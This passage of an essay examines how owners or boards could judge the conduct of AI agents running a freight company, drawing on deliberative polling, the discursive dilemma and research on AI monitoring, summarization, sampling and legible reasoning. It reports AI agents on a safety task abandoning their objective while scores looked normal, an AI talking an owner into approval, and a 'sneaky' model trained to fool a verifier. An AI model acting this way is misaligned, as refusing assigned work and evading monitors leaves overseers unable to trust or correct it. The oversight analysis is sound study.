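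To check whether the verdict varies with values, the overseer can imagine the same enlargement applied to two owners. One grew up in the valley and promised the grocer's father that the trucks would keep coming. The other bought the company last year as an investment. If the enlarged investor approves the withdrawal and the enlarged local owner condemns it, the verdict seems to depend on what they cared about. If both approve, the enlargement may have overwritten their values, or there may be a fact that both would care about, such as a failing bridge on the only road in. Trying a third owner, who cares far more about the valley than about the drivers' safety, would help show which explanation is right. The verdict also has to vary in the right direction. An enlargement that turned everyone who loved the valley against it, and everyone else in its favor, would be useless even though its verdicts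 depended heavily on values.

This check is easy to run on an AI system that predicts verdicts, because the overseer only has to change the description of the owner. But the system might respond to the mere mention of the valley, so a careful overseer would mention the valley in every description and vary only how the owner feels about it.

Order is easy to vary as well. Ten bodies of material, such as the accounts, the drivers' letters and the town records, have over 3.6 million possible orders, and the overseer could try a hundred of them. If 95 led to the same verdict, the order probably wouldn't matter much. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the trials have the same fault. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information. In the freight company that idea would probably be the route score, so some of the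 trials should leave it out and rely on what drivers and customers say.

The last condition can show why an enlarged owner has changed their mind. Suppose the enlarged owner who grew up in the valley now approves because the agents found the failing bridge in an inspection report. This takes a minute to explain, and the actual owner, who cares about the drivers, will probably agree immediately. Suppose instead that the enlarged owner approves because the average route score has risen from 52 to 58. The actual owner can understand this explanation and still see no reason to leave the valley, which is good evidence that the enlarged owner is no longer applying the actual owner's values.

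Explaining things back requires a conversation, which brings back Hyun's problem. A proud owner may reject good reasons because they dislike the lecture, a tired one may agree in order to end it, and a skilled AI system may talk an owner into approval. It would help to give the owner the best case on each side in writing, with a length limit and a week to think it over alone. Some sound reasons will still be too complicated for this, so an owner who insists on the condition will sometimes reject conduct that served their aims.

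An enlarged owner can comprehend everything and still fail these conditions. Suppose the owner from the valley and the investor each spend two years studying the agents' records and the route score. By the end, both can answer any question about the month's work, including how much the grocer has lost. Both approve of the withdrawal because the average score has gone up, and every other owner who does the same agrees, whatever they cared about at the start.

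Suppose that both owners, before any enlargement, spend two and a half hours with the table of deliveries to the 900 towns. The owner from the valley calls the office, furious, while the investor reads to the end and doesn't object. Neither understands why the agents left, and the valley owner might calm down on hearing about the bridge. But at this point their verdicts still depend on what each of them cares about, while the verdicts of their enlarged selves do not.

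## Does it help if the principal is a group?

The freight owner has so far been one person, but many principals are groups. A board directs a company, a cabinet directs a ministry, and an electorate directs a government, at least in theory. A group might avoid some of the problems of enlarging a single mind. Three directors could divide the 40,000 contracts and each read their share in about seven months. Unlike the hypothetical copies of one owner, they would also differ from one another, so a director who grew up in the valley might ask about the towns when the other two never would.

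### Knowing through other people

A group can know things that no member could have found out alone. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a physics article with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment and collecting the data each took about 50 person-years. Five groups in different places then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that involved a certain kind of short-lived particle. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the article.

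Hardwig argued that it is rational to rely on other people in this way, even for someone who couldn't follow their reasons. He imagined a chain of five people. A knows one fact and B knows another. C takes A's word and draws a conclusion from it. D combines C's conclusion with B's fact to reach a further one, and E takes D's word for that. Nobody has all the evidence for the final conclusion. Hardwig suggested that either D and E know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the community of five knows it although no individual does.

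On either answer, a board could know more about the agents' work than any director. One director might know which stops the agents canceled, another which towns depended on them, and a third that no other carrier comes within a hundred miles. But in Hardwig's chain, C and D combine the separate pieces of knowledge, and that step is essential. If no director does that, it would be odd to say that the board knows the valley is cut off, just as it would be odd to say so of a filing cabinet containing the same three facts.

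The directors would also have to decide whom to trust. Hardwig pointed out that laypeople can check an expert only by asking other experts or by looking for signs of bias and bad faith. He worried less about bias among experts, because their peers can test their arguments and expose it. A director who relies on another director's report is in a fairly good position, since they can question each other and both know the business. But when the whole board relies on the agents, no director can test the agents' arguments as a peer would.

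The directors can rely on trust to learn that the valley has lost its trucks. They may still disagree about whether that is acceptable, and then it isn't obvious what the board as a whole thinks.

### Three directors and two premises

Suppose the directors agree that leaving the valley is acceptable if and only if the losses on the valley routes are too great for the company to bear and the company owes the towns no further service. The directors are fully informed, and they vote as follows.

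| | Are the losses too great? | Is the company free of any obligation? | Is leaving acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board approves of the withdrawal if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, but rejects it by two to one if it votes on the withdrawal directly.

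Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In a lecture, Mongin traces it to a 1993 article by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges have to decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit discuss their 2002 theorem, which shows that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can give consistent results for every combination of consistent opinions while counting all members equally and treating all propositions alike. A board can avoid the problem only by giving up at least one of these conditions. If it votes on the premises, for example, it treats premises differently from conclusions.

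If the board votes on the conclusion, it contradicts premises that it accepts. If it votes on the premises, it ends up "adopting a course that a majority individually reject", as Pettit puts it in a 2016 Futility Closet quotation (*The Discursive Dilemma*).

More information helps if the directors disagree about facts. If the third director had misread the accounts, an hour with the right table might change that vote, and the withdrawal would then pass under both procedures. But even if the directors all know exactly how much the valley loses and have read the letter to the grocer's father, they may still disagree about how much loss is too much or whether the letter still binds the company, and more reading might not settle either question.

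So "the board's informed verdict" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a procedure. If the agents draft the agenda, they can get approval by putting two questions to the board and rejection by putting one, without misinforming anyone. The board can prevent this by fixing its procedure in advance. Most company boards vote on resolutions as a whole, which seems right for a test of endorsement because each director then judges the conduct itself. But courts and many public bodies have to give reasons, and those reasons may commit them to something most of their members oppose.

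### Apart or together

There are two ways to idealize a board. Each director could study good tables alone for three months and then vote, or the directors could go through the material together and argue about it.

Working alone keeps each verdict closer to the director who gives it, and nobody gives in to a forceful colleague. But directors who work together can correct each other, and this may make the dilemma less likely. Majority voting stays consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is at one end and everyone who says no is at the other. No such line exists for the three directors. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues found that deliberative polls, in which a sample of the public discusses an issue in depth, moved participants' rankings of policies toward a comparable order, with a larger effect on less prominent issues.

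Discussion can also make a group's judgment worse. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people who already lean one way tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other, partly because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and partly because they want to keep up with the rest of the group. A board of three cost-cutters might approve the withdrawal with more enthusiasm after a day of discussion than any of them had at the start.

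A recent experiment suggests that people can do some of their deliberation before they meet as a group. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI system helped participants think through their views before a group discussion. Of those participants, 30.1% changed their rating of a policy before the discussion, compared with 17.4% in a control group. By the end of the discussion, overall opinion change was about the same in both, so the AI system may just have brought forward changes that would have happened anyway. That would mildly support idealizing directors separately, although individuals may have ended up with different views even if the averages were similar.

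### Estimating how an informed public would vote

Political scientists have tried to estimate what an electorate would think if it knew more. Some define people's interests much as the philosophers do. Scott Althaus's book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes Jane Mansbridge's definition of interests as what people would prefer with perfect information, including what they would learn by living out the consequences of each choice.

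What researchers can measure is much more modest. In a 1996 article called *Uninformed Votes*, Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections, 1972 to 1992, in which the interviewers had also rated how much each person knew about politics. He compared people of similar backgrounds who knew different amounts. If well-informed rural nurses in their forties mostly voted for one candidate and poorly informed ones were evenly split, he assumed that the second group would have voted like the first if they had known as much. In simplified form, his model was

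*p* = Φ(*I* · *a* + (1 − *I*) · *b*).

Here *p* is the probability that a person votes for a given candidate, and *I* is how informed they are, from 0 to 1. Their background predicts a score of *a* if they are fully informed and *b* if they are completely uninformed, and Φ turns a score into a probability. With *a* and *b* estimated from the surveys, setting *I* to 1 for everyone gives the predicted vote of a fully informed electorate.

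The average voter's probability of voting for a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes this as people's choices falling about halfway between fully informed choices and coin flips. Many of the differences canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

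Being a group does help in this respect when members' mistakes offset each other. The group's uninformed verdict can then be close to its informed one even when most individual verdicts are not. But the freight company's directors all read the same monthly report, so if it leaves out the valley, a hundred directors would miss it just as three would.

In 1998, Althaus applied a similar method to policy opinions, using people's answers to factual questions in place of interviewers' ratings. Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* quotes a skeptical response by the political scientist Robert Erikson. He found it curious that, on economic issues, the simulated informed public was friendlier to free markets and more opposed to government services, but also more supportive of taxation.

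This may not be what people would think if they knew more, because the method doesn't give anyone new information. It compares people who know a lot about politics with people who know less, and these groups may differ in ways that age, income and schooling don't capture. If people who enjoy following politics also tend to have a certain temperament, or to hear the news from certain friends, the method will count the influence of temperament or friends as an effect of information. More survey questions would reduce this problem but not remove it.

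It therefore helps to compare these estimates with what happens when real people learn more. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, made this comparison using a single set of respondents who had taken part in a deliberative poll. The statistical method and the poll gave broadly similar results. The public's overall opinion changed only modestly on most issues, but substantially on a significant minority. Because the two methods are so different, their rough agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method, which was the reason for trying several ways to reach the idealized owner's verdict.

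### A long weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time and good conditions to consider it. Organizers survey a random sample, give its members a briefing with arguments on each side, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. Then everyone fills in the same survey again, in private. The groups don't have to reach agreement or vote.

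*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known American example, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals before and after, and a control group of 844 people who stayed at home answered nearly the same questions.

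Some opinions changed a lot. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take in fewer refugees fell from 65% before the weekend to 34% afterward. Republican support for DACA, a program that protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. On some of the most ambitious proposals for redistribution, Democrats' views changed by about 40 points. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had sharply divided them. The control group's opinions hardly changed.

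Ten months later, most of the change had disappeared. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, placed participants' answers to the 26 divisive questions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 before the weekend to 3.17 at its end, then rose to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, participants showed little or no lasting change in their policy views.

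The article argues that this doesn't matter if the purpose is to advise a government, since the advice should come from people who have the arguments fresh in mind. The same is true of the freight company's board, which could record its verdict and reasons at the end of the three months. But the reversal makes it harder to say which opinion is the person's own. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, or a bitter election campaign may have pushed them back toward their parties. They may also have been swayed by the friendly mood of the weekend and thought better of it at home. Reminding them of the arguments and asking again would help distinguish these explanations.

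Some evidence suggests that people saw the changes as their own. Participants rated the event very highly, and over 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Ten months later, they were more likely than the control group to think their political opinions were worth listening to. These responses don't show that participants stood by every opinion they left Dallas with, but they suggest that participants didn't feel manipulated.

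Fishkin and colleagues also report that in October 2020, participants who had been in Dallas favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. They suggest that the weekend made participants more engaged in politics, which led them to follow the campaign more closely and connect their vote with their views.

Much of that gap may have existed before the weekend. The participants had more formal education than the control group, included somewhat fewer Republicans, and were already about a third of a point more liberal on the ten-point scale. The weekend moved them by slightly less than that, on average across all 26 questions. Fishkin and colleagues accounted for people's starting views in a model that predicted how each participant would vote. Its predictions were close for most participants, but underestimated support for Biden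 among people with middling views. So the weekend probably affected some votes, but it is unclear by how much.

### Who writes the briefing?

Any change of opinion in Dallas might have come partly from the briefing. An advisory committee with a range of political views and experts from opposing sides checked it for accuracy and balance. But someone still had to pick the 47 proposals and the arguments for each. Giving two sides equal space implies that both deserve to be taken seriously, which may itself draw readers toward the middle. A committee that balances Republican and Democratic arguments can also leave out an option that neither party supports.

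The experiment can't show how much the briefing mattered, because everyone in Dallas got the same one and the control group got none. Fishkin and colleagues point out that in earlier deliberative polls people who received only information changed their views little or not at all, so the briefing alone can't have caused the change. But it could still have steered the discussions. An experiment could test this by having two committees write separate briefings, giving each to half the participants, and checking whether the two halves reach the same views.

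An advisory committee could also check a briefing that the freight agents wrote for the directors, but it might not notice that the table of towns was missing.

AI systems have also begun to run deliberations and write up what people think. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a Stanford platform that has hosted dozens of deliberations since 2018. Its automated moderator manages a queue of speakers and, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), gives each person up to 45 seconds to speak. The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, drafts statements that a group might agree on and revises them after members criticize the draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that it did better than human mediators at finding common ground and left groups less divided. Its first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion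 to their numbers, but its revisions gave minority views more than their share. A board using such a system might welcome that change or might never notice it.

An AI system can also take the place of the other participants. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed proposals from four earlier deliberative polls with one of six AI models. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said they had changed their views. Support for the proposals generally moved in the same direction as it had in the original polls. Conversations about travel had no such effect.

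Ten minutes with a chatbot therefore did some of what a weekend with other people had done. But the conversations with AI left the gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, while the original polls had narrowed it by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Perhaps people need to meet their opponents before they move toward them. The freight company's directors might each become better informed by talking to an AI system and still be split.

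### Beyond what real people can do

These studies are good evidence about modest idealization. When people get balanced information and time to talk, their opinions often shift, sometimes a lot, and they mostly seem content with the process. They are still recognizably the same people, and researchers can check this by interviewing them again ten months later.

But the participants in Dallas spent only about three hours in sessions on each issue. They had ordinary memories and discussed subjects such as taxes and refugees, which they had heard about all their lives. The statistical estimates don't go any further, since they count people as "fully informed" if they know about as much as the most knowledgeable people in the survey. A director who held every contract in mind, or who had read for 3,400 working years, would be far outside the range of either method. We also can't predict where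 another three thousand hours would take Republicans on refugees from the 31 points they moved in three.

The only way to go further is to simulate people. Several projects already use AI agents as stand-ins for people, though for convenience rather than superhuman comprehension. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that AI support people's reasoning but leave the conclusions to them. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that this still requires participants to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and explores AI representatives that deliberate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) offers some support for this approach, citing a 2024 finding that such representatives predict a person's policy choices better than the person's political orientation does.

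Predicting what someone would choose is easier than predicting how they would change. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that in 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents matched human groups on the quality of the process. But they improved only a little on a measure of how consistently a group's members connect their reasons with their preferences. The gains were mostly on practical questions and were smallest on ethically contested ones, where the freight company's directors would need the most help.

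In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested the stand-ins against real people. They gave AI agents the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and compared the agents' answers to eight policy questions with national surveys. On average, the share of agents who held a view differed from the share of real people who held it by 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group favored a policy more than another, the agents reproduced the difference in the right direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. The agents also agreed with each other far more than real people do. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region gave identical answers on the original questionnaire nearly half the time, while two real people matched in the same way did so at most 8% of the time.

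The agents then debated in groups of six. They answered each other politely, and between 35% and 50% changed sides. But when Jang and colleagues had the same agents argue without seeing each other's contributions, the groups' final positions were nearly the same, so most of the shift wasn't a response to what the others said. A one-line reminder of their starting position greatly reduced the shift.

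The last test used a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Koreans considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of 498 respondents. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. The models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, and better methods may well do better. But Jang and colleagues could check their agents against the real panel's answers, whereas an overseer who simulated a board of directors with enormously enlarged minds would have no such answers.

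## Could a weaker standard than full comprehension do the job?

Nobody can check what an owner or board with greatly enlarged understanding would decide, so it might be better to ask less of the actual owner or board. People run hospitals and armies without comprehending everything that happens there. They rely on summaries, complaints, spot checks and rules, and they sometimes refuse to use methods that nobody can explain. Each of these practices suggests a weaker standard for AI organizations. The valley that lost its trucks is a hard case for all of these standards, because no single contract shows the loss.

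### Summaries that lead to the same verdict

A sufficient summary leaves things out but leads the owner to the same verdict as the full record would. The idea comes from statistics. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times to estimate how often it lands heads. The full record is a list of 1,000 results, but once they have counted the heads, the order of the results adds nothing to the estimate. In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher called such a number a sufficient statistic.

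For the freight company, let *c* be a month's conduct, *s(c)* its summary and *V(c)* the verdict the owner would reach on comprehending all of *c*. The summary is sufficient if, for any two possible months *c* and *c′*,

s(c) = s(c′) ⇒ V(c) = V(c′).

In other words, nothing the summary leaves out would change the verdict. For example, an investor who cares only about profit and lawsuits could judge the month from one audited page that reports both.

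The owner who grew up in the valley can't judge the month from a report that 93% of small towns kept their trucks. The 60 towns that lost theirs could be scattered across the country and have other carriers, or they could lie along one river and have none. The owner might accept the first case and reject the second.

Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), which retells one of the company's risk reports, several AI agents on a safety research task abandoned their objective and went back to refining older techniques. The refusal spread through a shared notebook while the automated scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook. The scores were not a sufficient summary, because they looked much the same whether or not the agents were doing their assigned work.

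To certify a summary, someone has to show that no two months with the same summary would get different verdicts from the owner. That means working out what the owner would think of each month if they fully comprehended it, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. A statistician avoids this problem by assuming that every toss of the coin has the same chance of landing heads and that no toss affects another. It is then easy to prove that the order is irrelevant. If the coin wears down and lands heads more often toward the end, the total is no longer sufficient. Nobody, including the freight owner, has a comparable model of what the owner cares about.

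The shortest sufficient summary would be a single word, "approve" or "reject", from someone who already knew what the owner would decide. The owner would learn nothing about the month from it, so even a guaranteed summary can leave the owner with no understanding.

Sometimes people can certify a summary without comprehending the original. A proof checker's acceptance is enough to establish that a theorem is true, because every accepted proof of the same statement gets the same verdict. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI announced a broad range of new results with Lean proofs. But a Lean file is not a sufficient summary of how the company got its results. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), an independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted asks AI companies to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken,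 the estimated cost, and how many problems of similar difficulty the models tried and failed to solve.

People can also check summaries against the originals when the originals are short enough to read. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this after it let its model Claude operate computers for users. A request to click a button might be part of a software test or part of a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and often only the pattern of many requests shows which. An AI model therefore summarized each interaction in a few hundred tokens, and then summarized hundreds of these summaries together. Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful.

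The overall summaries were harder to assess because they contained more abstract inferences. When one suggested misuse, reviewers read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the overall summaries highly reliable, but because they started from suspicious summaries, they learned less about misuse that the summaries had left out. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested AI monitors that judged agents' actions and found an average accuracy of only 77%. Summarizing in stages improved the monitors' performance by up to 13%, but they remained unreliable.

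The freight owner could test the company's summaries on regions small enough to comprehend. The owner would judge a region from its summary, spend a week on its contracts and customers, and then judge it again. If the judgment stayed the same in 20 randomly chosen regions, the owner could be 95% confident that the summaries are misleading for fewer than 14% of all such regions. The test would take 20 weeks and would not cover effects that cross regional boundaries. For example, if the river runs through three regions, each might seem to have lost only a few remote stops.

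### Would any fact make the owner object?

Under an objection test, conduct passes unless the actual owner would object on learning some true fact simple enough for them to grasp. The withdrawal easily fails. The owner could read "Sixty towns along one river have lost all their trucks, and no other carrier comes within a hundred miles" in ten seconds. They would not need greater intelligence to respond, and their response would depend on what they care about now.

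The objection test has to count facts that the owner doesn't know yet. If it counted only what the owner already believed, an owner who had never heard about the valley would have no objection, and the test would be no better than a signature on the monthly report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a similar choice about defeaters, which are considerations that undermine a belief. Suppose someone looks at widgets under a blue light and forms a belief about their color. Some philosophers would say that the defeater is the fact that the light is blue, while others would say that it is the person's own belief that the light is blue, if they have one.

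But a true fact can mislead. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* quotes a story in which friends watch a priest marry a couple. Nobody there knows that the bishop has gone mad and falsely denounced the priest as a fraud. The friends seem to know that the couple are married, but if they heard only about the denunciation, they would no longer be justified in believing it. In the freight company, a former driver might falsely accuse the agents of faking safety records. It would be true that the driver had made the accusation, and an owner who heard nothing else would object to the agents' conduct.

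A better version of the test counts an objection only if it survives further facts. Conduct then fails if

∃f ∀g Objects(f, g),

or "there is a true fact *f* such that, whatever further true fact *g* the owner learns, the owner still objects". A debate between AI systems is one way to look for *f*. The more replies an objection has to survive, however, the more the owner has to learn, and the closer the test comes to requiring full information. In practice the owner would have to stop after a fixed number of replies.

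The people affected can also supply objections. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself inspects samples of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and investigates their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms is more efficient and doesn't mean Congress has given up its responsibility. Political scientists have continued to argue about how much control this leaves Congress. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically and another that trusts oversight to deal with the problem.

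In the freight company, the grocer is the alarm, and can call the owner the first day a delivery fails to arrive. But alarms work only if people notice a harm, trace it to the company and can reach someone who will listen. Suppose the agents had also started charging slightly more to customers who never compare prices. Each customer would see only their own bill, so it might be years before anyone complained.

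The test can also be too hard to pass. If each of the 40,000 changes had a one-in-a-thousand chance of involving something the owner would dislike, an average month would contain 40 such changes, and almost no month would pass. The owner therefore has to distinguish a complaint about one contract from an objection to the whole month. The test as stated also counts an objection to any true description of the facts. This is strict, but it makes it harder for the agents to get approval by choosing their words.

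The weaker standard's worst fault is that it favors agents nobody can understand. If the reason to object lies deep in the route score and takes months to explain, the actual owner can't grasp it, and the conduct passes. Agents that reasoned in plainer terms would face more objections. To prevent this, the owner could treat the lack of an explanation as a reason to object, since anyone can grasp the fact that nobody can explain why the agents left the valley.

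### Reading 300 contracts at random

Auditors and factory inspectors rely on random samples because a small sample can reveal a good deal about a large population. If 1% of the agents' decisions have a fault, the chance that a random sample of *n* decisions includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>.

This reaches 95% at *n* = 299. The required sample size hardly depends on the company's size, so reading 299 contracts would be enough whether the company had 40,000 or 40 million. At five minutes each, the owner could read them in about 25 hours.

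That calculation assumes the owner recognizes every fault. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If the owner were no better at recognizing faulty contracts, they would have to read about 2,200 contracts for the same 95% chance, which would take more than a month.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters. If one decision among the 40,000 is terrible, a sample of 300 has a 0.75% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the owner would have to read 38,000 contracts. Reviewers can improve their odds by looking harder where a mistake would do more damage. Osmani (2026) recommends this for software in *Agentic Code Review*, where the right amount of review depends on what happens if the code breaks. This would help the owner with bridge inspections and large debts, which people already know are dangerous. But reviewers would give low priority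 to a change from daily to weekly pickups at a general store, because it looks harmless.

The valley case shows a different weakness. The 600 contracts that ended its service are 1.5% of the total, so a sample of 300 would include four or five of them on average and would miss them all only about 1% of the time. But the ones the owner read would probably each concern a different town, and each would look like a sensible saving. The chance that the sample includes all ten contracts for any particular town is less than one in a billion billion.

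Reading more contracts would not help an owner who judged them one at a time. In another month, the agents might also cut 600 services but take only one from each of 600 towns, so that every town kept most of its trucks. If each cut is acceptable on its own, the owner will find nothing wrong in either month, even after reading every contract. The months differ in how the cuts are distributed, which nobody can see in a single contract.

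The owner could instead check all the services in 45 randomly chosen towns, which would give a better than 95% chance of including at least one town that had lost them all. But somebody would first have to decide to sample by town.

### Approving the rules instead of the conduct

Shareholders approve a company's articles of association but don't vote on its contracts. The freight owner could similarly approve a few pages of rules and accept whatever the agents do within them. An ordinary person can read, understand and debate these rules before the agents start work. A program can enforce any rules that are exact.

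An owner can't consider all of an agent's actions in advance, because agents can do things that nobody has thought of. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with older automatic systems, such as trading programs and spacecraft, which carry out strategies that people have specified. Given a goal in ordinary language, an agent can produce a course of action that did not exist until someone set the goal. But Foster notes that an agent is still limited by its permissions and computing power. An owner can therefore approve limits on what agents are able to do without foreseeing their plans.

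Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar problem in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which lawmakers wrote before agents were widely used. The Act relies partly on assessments made before a system goes into service, and on a clear division of responsibility among the companies involved. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these arrangements depend on a system's limits and risks staying fairly stable, and become prone to failure when agents act and adapt by themselves.

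Their opening example is a vending machine that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. Claude was told to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit, but it sold metal cubes below cost and once offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A spending limit would still have contained the damage, even though no sensible list of rules for a vending machine would have mentioned live fish.

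Rules also have consequences that the people who approve them don't see. Suppose the owner approves a rule that every route must cover its costs, and the agents follow it exactly. The valley routes lose money, so the agents stop sending trucks there. The withdrawal follows from the rule and the accounts, but the owner hadn't worked this out, and most people wouldn't say that the owner had endorsed leaving the valley. It may be fair to hold the owner responsible anyway when deciding who compensates the grocer, as people are held to contracts they sign without reading, but that doesn't show that the agents did what the owner wanted.

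A more specific rule might not protect the valley either. If every town must keep at least one truck, the agents could comply by sending one only once a month. If they must "treat small towns fairly", somebody has to decide what is fair in 900 towns. If the agents decide, the owner must again judge their conduct.

Procedural rules are more reliable because they don't require the owner to predict what will go wrong. For example, the owner could require the agents to notify every customer whose service they plan to cut, and then wait 30 days. The grocer would get a letter and would call before the last truck left, even if the owner had never thought of the valley, a river or a table of towns. But such a rule slows the company and gives little protection to affected people who aren't customers.

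### Allowing only what people can follow

The owner could instead forbid any conduct that people can't understand. The agents' work would have to be legible, meaning clear enough for a person to check. It is unclear how much worse the agents would perform under this rule.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured this on school mathematics. When they trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get correct answers, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. They then trained a "helpful" version to write correct solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, would accept. They also trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that would fool the verifier, and trained the verifier to tell the two apart. The helpful solutions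 became easier for people to check as well, but the model's accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the one trained only on correctness. They called this loss a legibility tax.

Later work suggests that the tax may be avoidable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used one model to solve problems and another, a "translator", to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weaker model could check. The solver's answers were right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained roughly in the older way. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

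Translation works well for mathematics, but it may not help the freight owner. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same answer, even by different reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues likewise point out that a reader can check a legible solution without knowing how the model arrived at it. That is enough for a theorem, since any sound argument will do. But the owner wants to judge the agents' conduct, and their real reasons are part of it. If a translator wrote a clear business case for leaving the valley, the owner could check it and still not know why the agents left.

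Studies of models' written reasoning give mixed evidence on whether more capable models are harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 examples of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models increasingly long portions of each example and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness, and the third most accurate ranked first. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also found only a weak relationship between a model's ability and how much its reasoning reveals. In mathematics, the relationship was positive for one model and negative for another.

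OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a way to make a model's reasoning more legible in exchange for more computation and slightly lower ability. A smaller model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and a monitor can better predict the smaller model's behavior from what it writes. OpenAI trained each model only once, so the size of this trade-off is uncertain.

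Requiring agents to send each other readable messages can slow them down. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that shared their internal states, the numbers a model computes before it chooses a word, instead of written messages. They were up to 14.6% more accurate than agents that wrote to each other, ran about four times as fast and produced at least 70% fewer tokens. The models were small, and in some comparisons accuracy hardly changed or fell slightly. But if the speed advantage holds for larger systems, an owner who insists on written messages may have to compete with companies whose agents work several times faster.

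Even that would not make the month's work comprehensible, because all 40,000 contracts are already in plain English. To follow them all, the owner would also have to limit their number. Someone working full-time can read about 2,000 contracts a month at five minutes each, so the agents could make only 5% as many changes as they do now. The withdrawal from the valley would then take 20 months, with about 30 of its contracts among the 2,000 the owner read each month. The owner could still miss the withdrawal, but the grocer would have much longer to call.

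A less demanding limit would require agents to state any large plan in terms the owner understands before acting on it. If an agent had decided to leave the valley, the owner would read "we propose to stop serving these 60 towns" and could refuse. This fails if no agent made that decision, because there was then no plan to state. Hundreds of agents may each have cut a service that was losing money.

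| Standard | What it asks of the principal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient summary | To judge the conduct from a short report | Differences that the report's writer didn't know would matter |
| Objection test | To respond to facts that other people or systems bring | Harms that nobody notices or can explain |
| Random sampling | To read about 300 decisions and recognize faults | Most rare disasters, and any pattern that no single decision shows |
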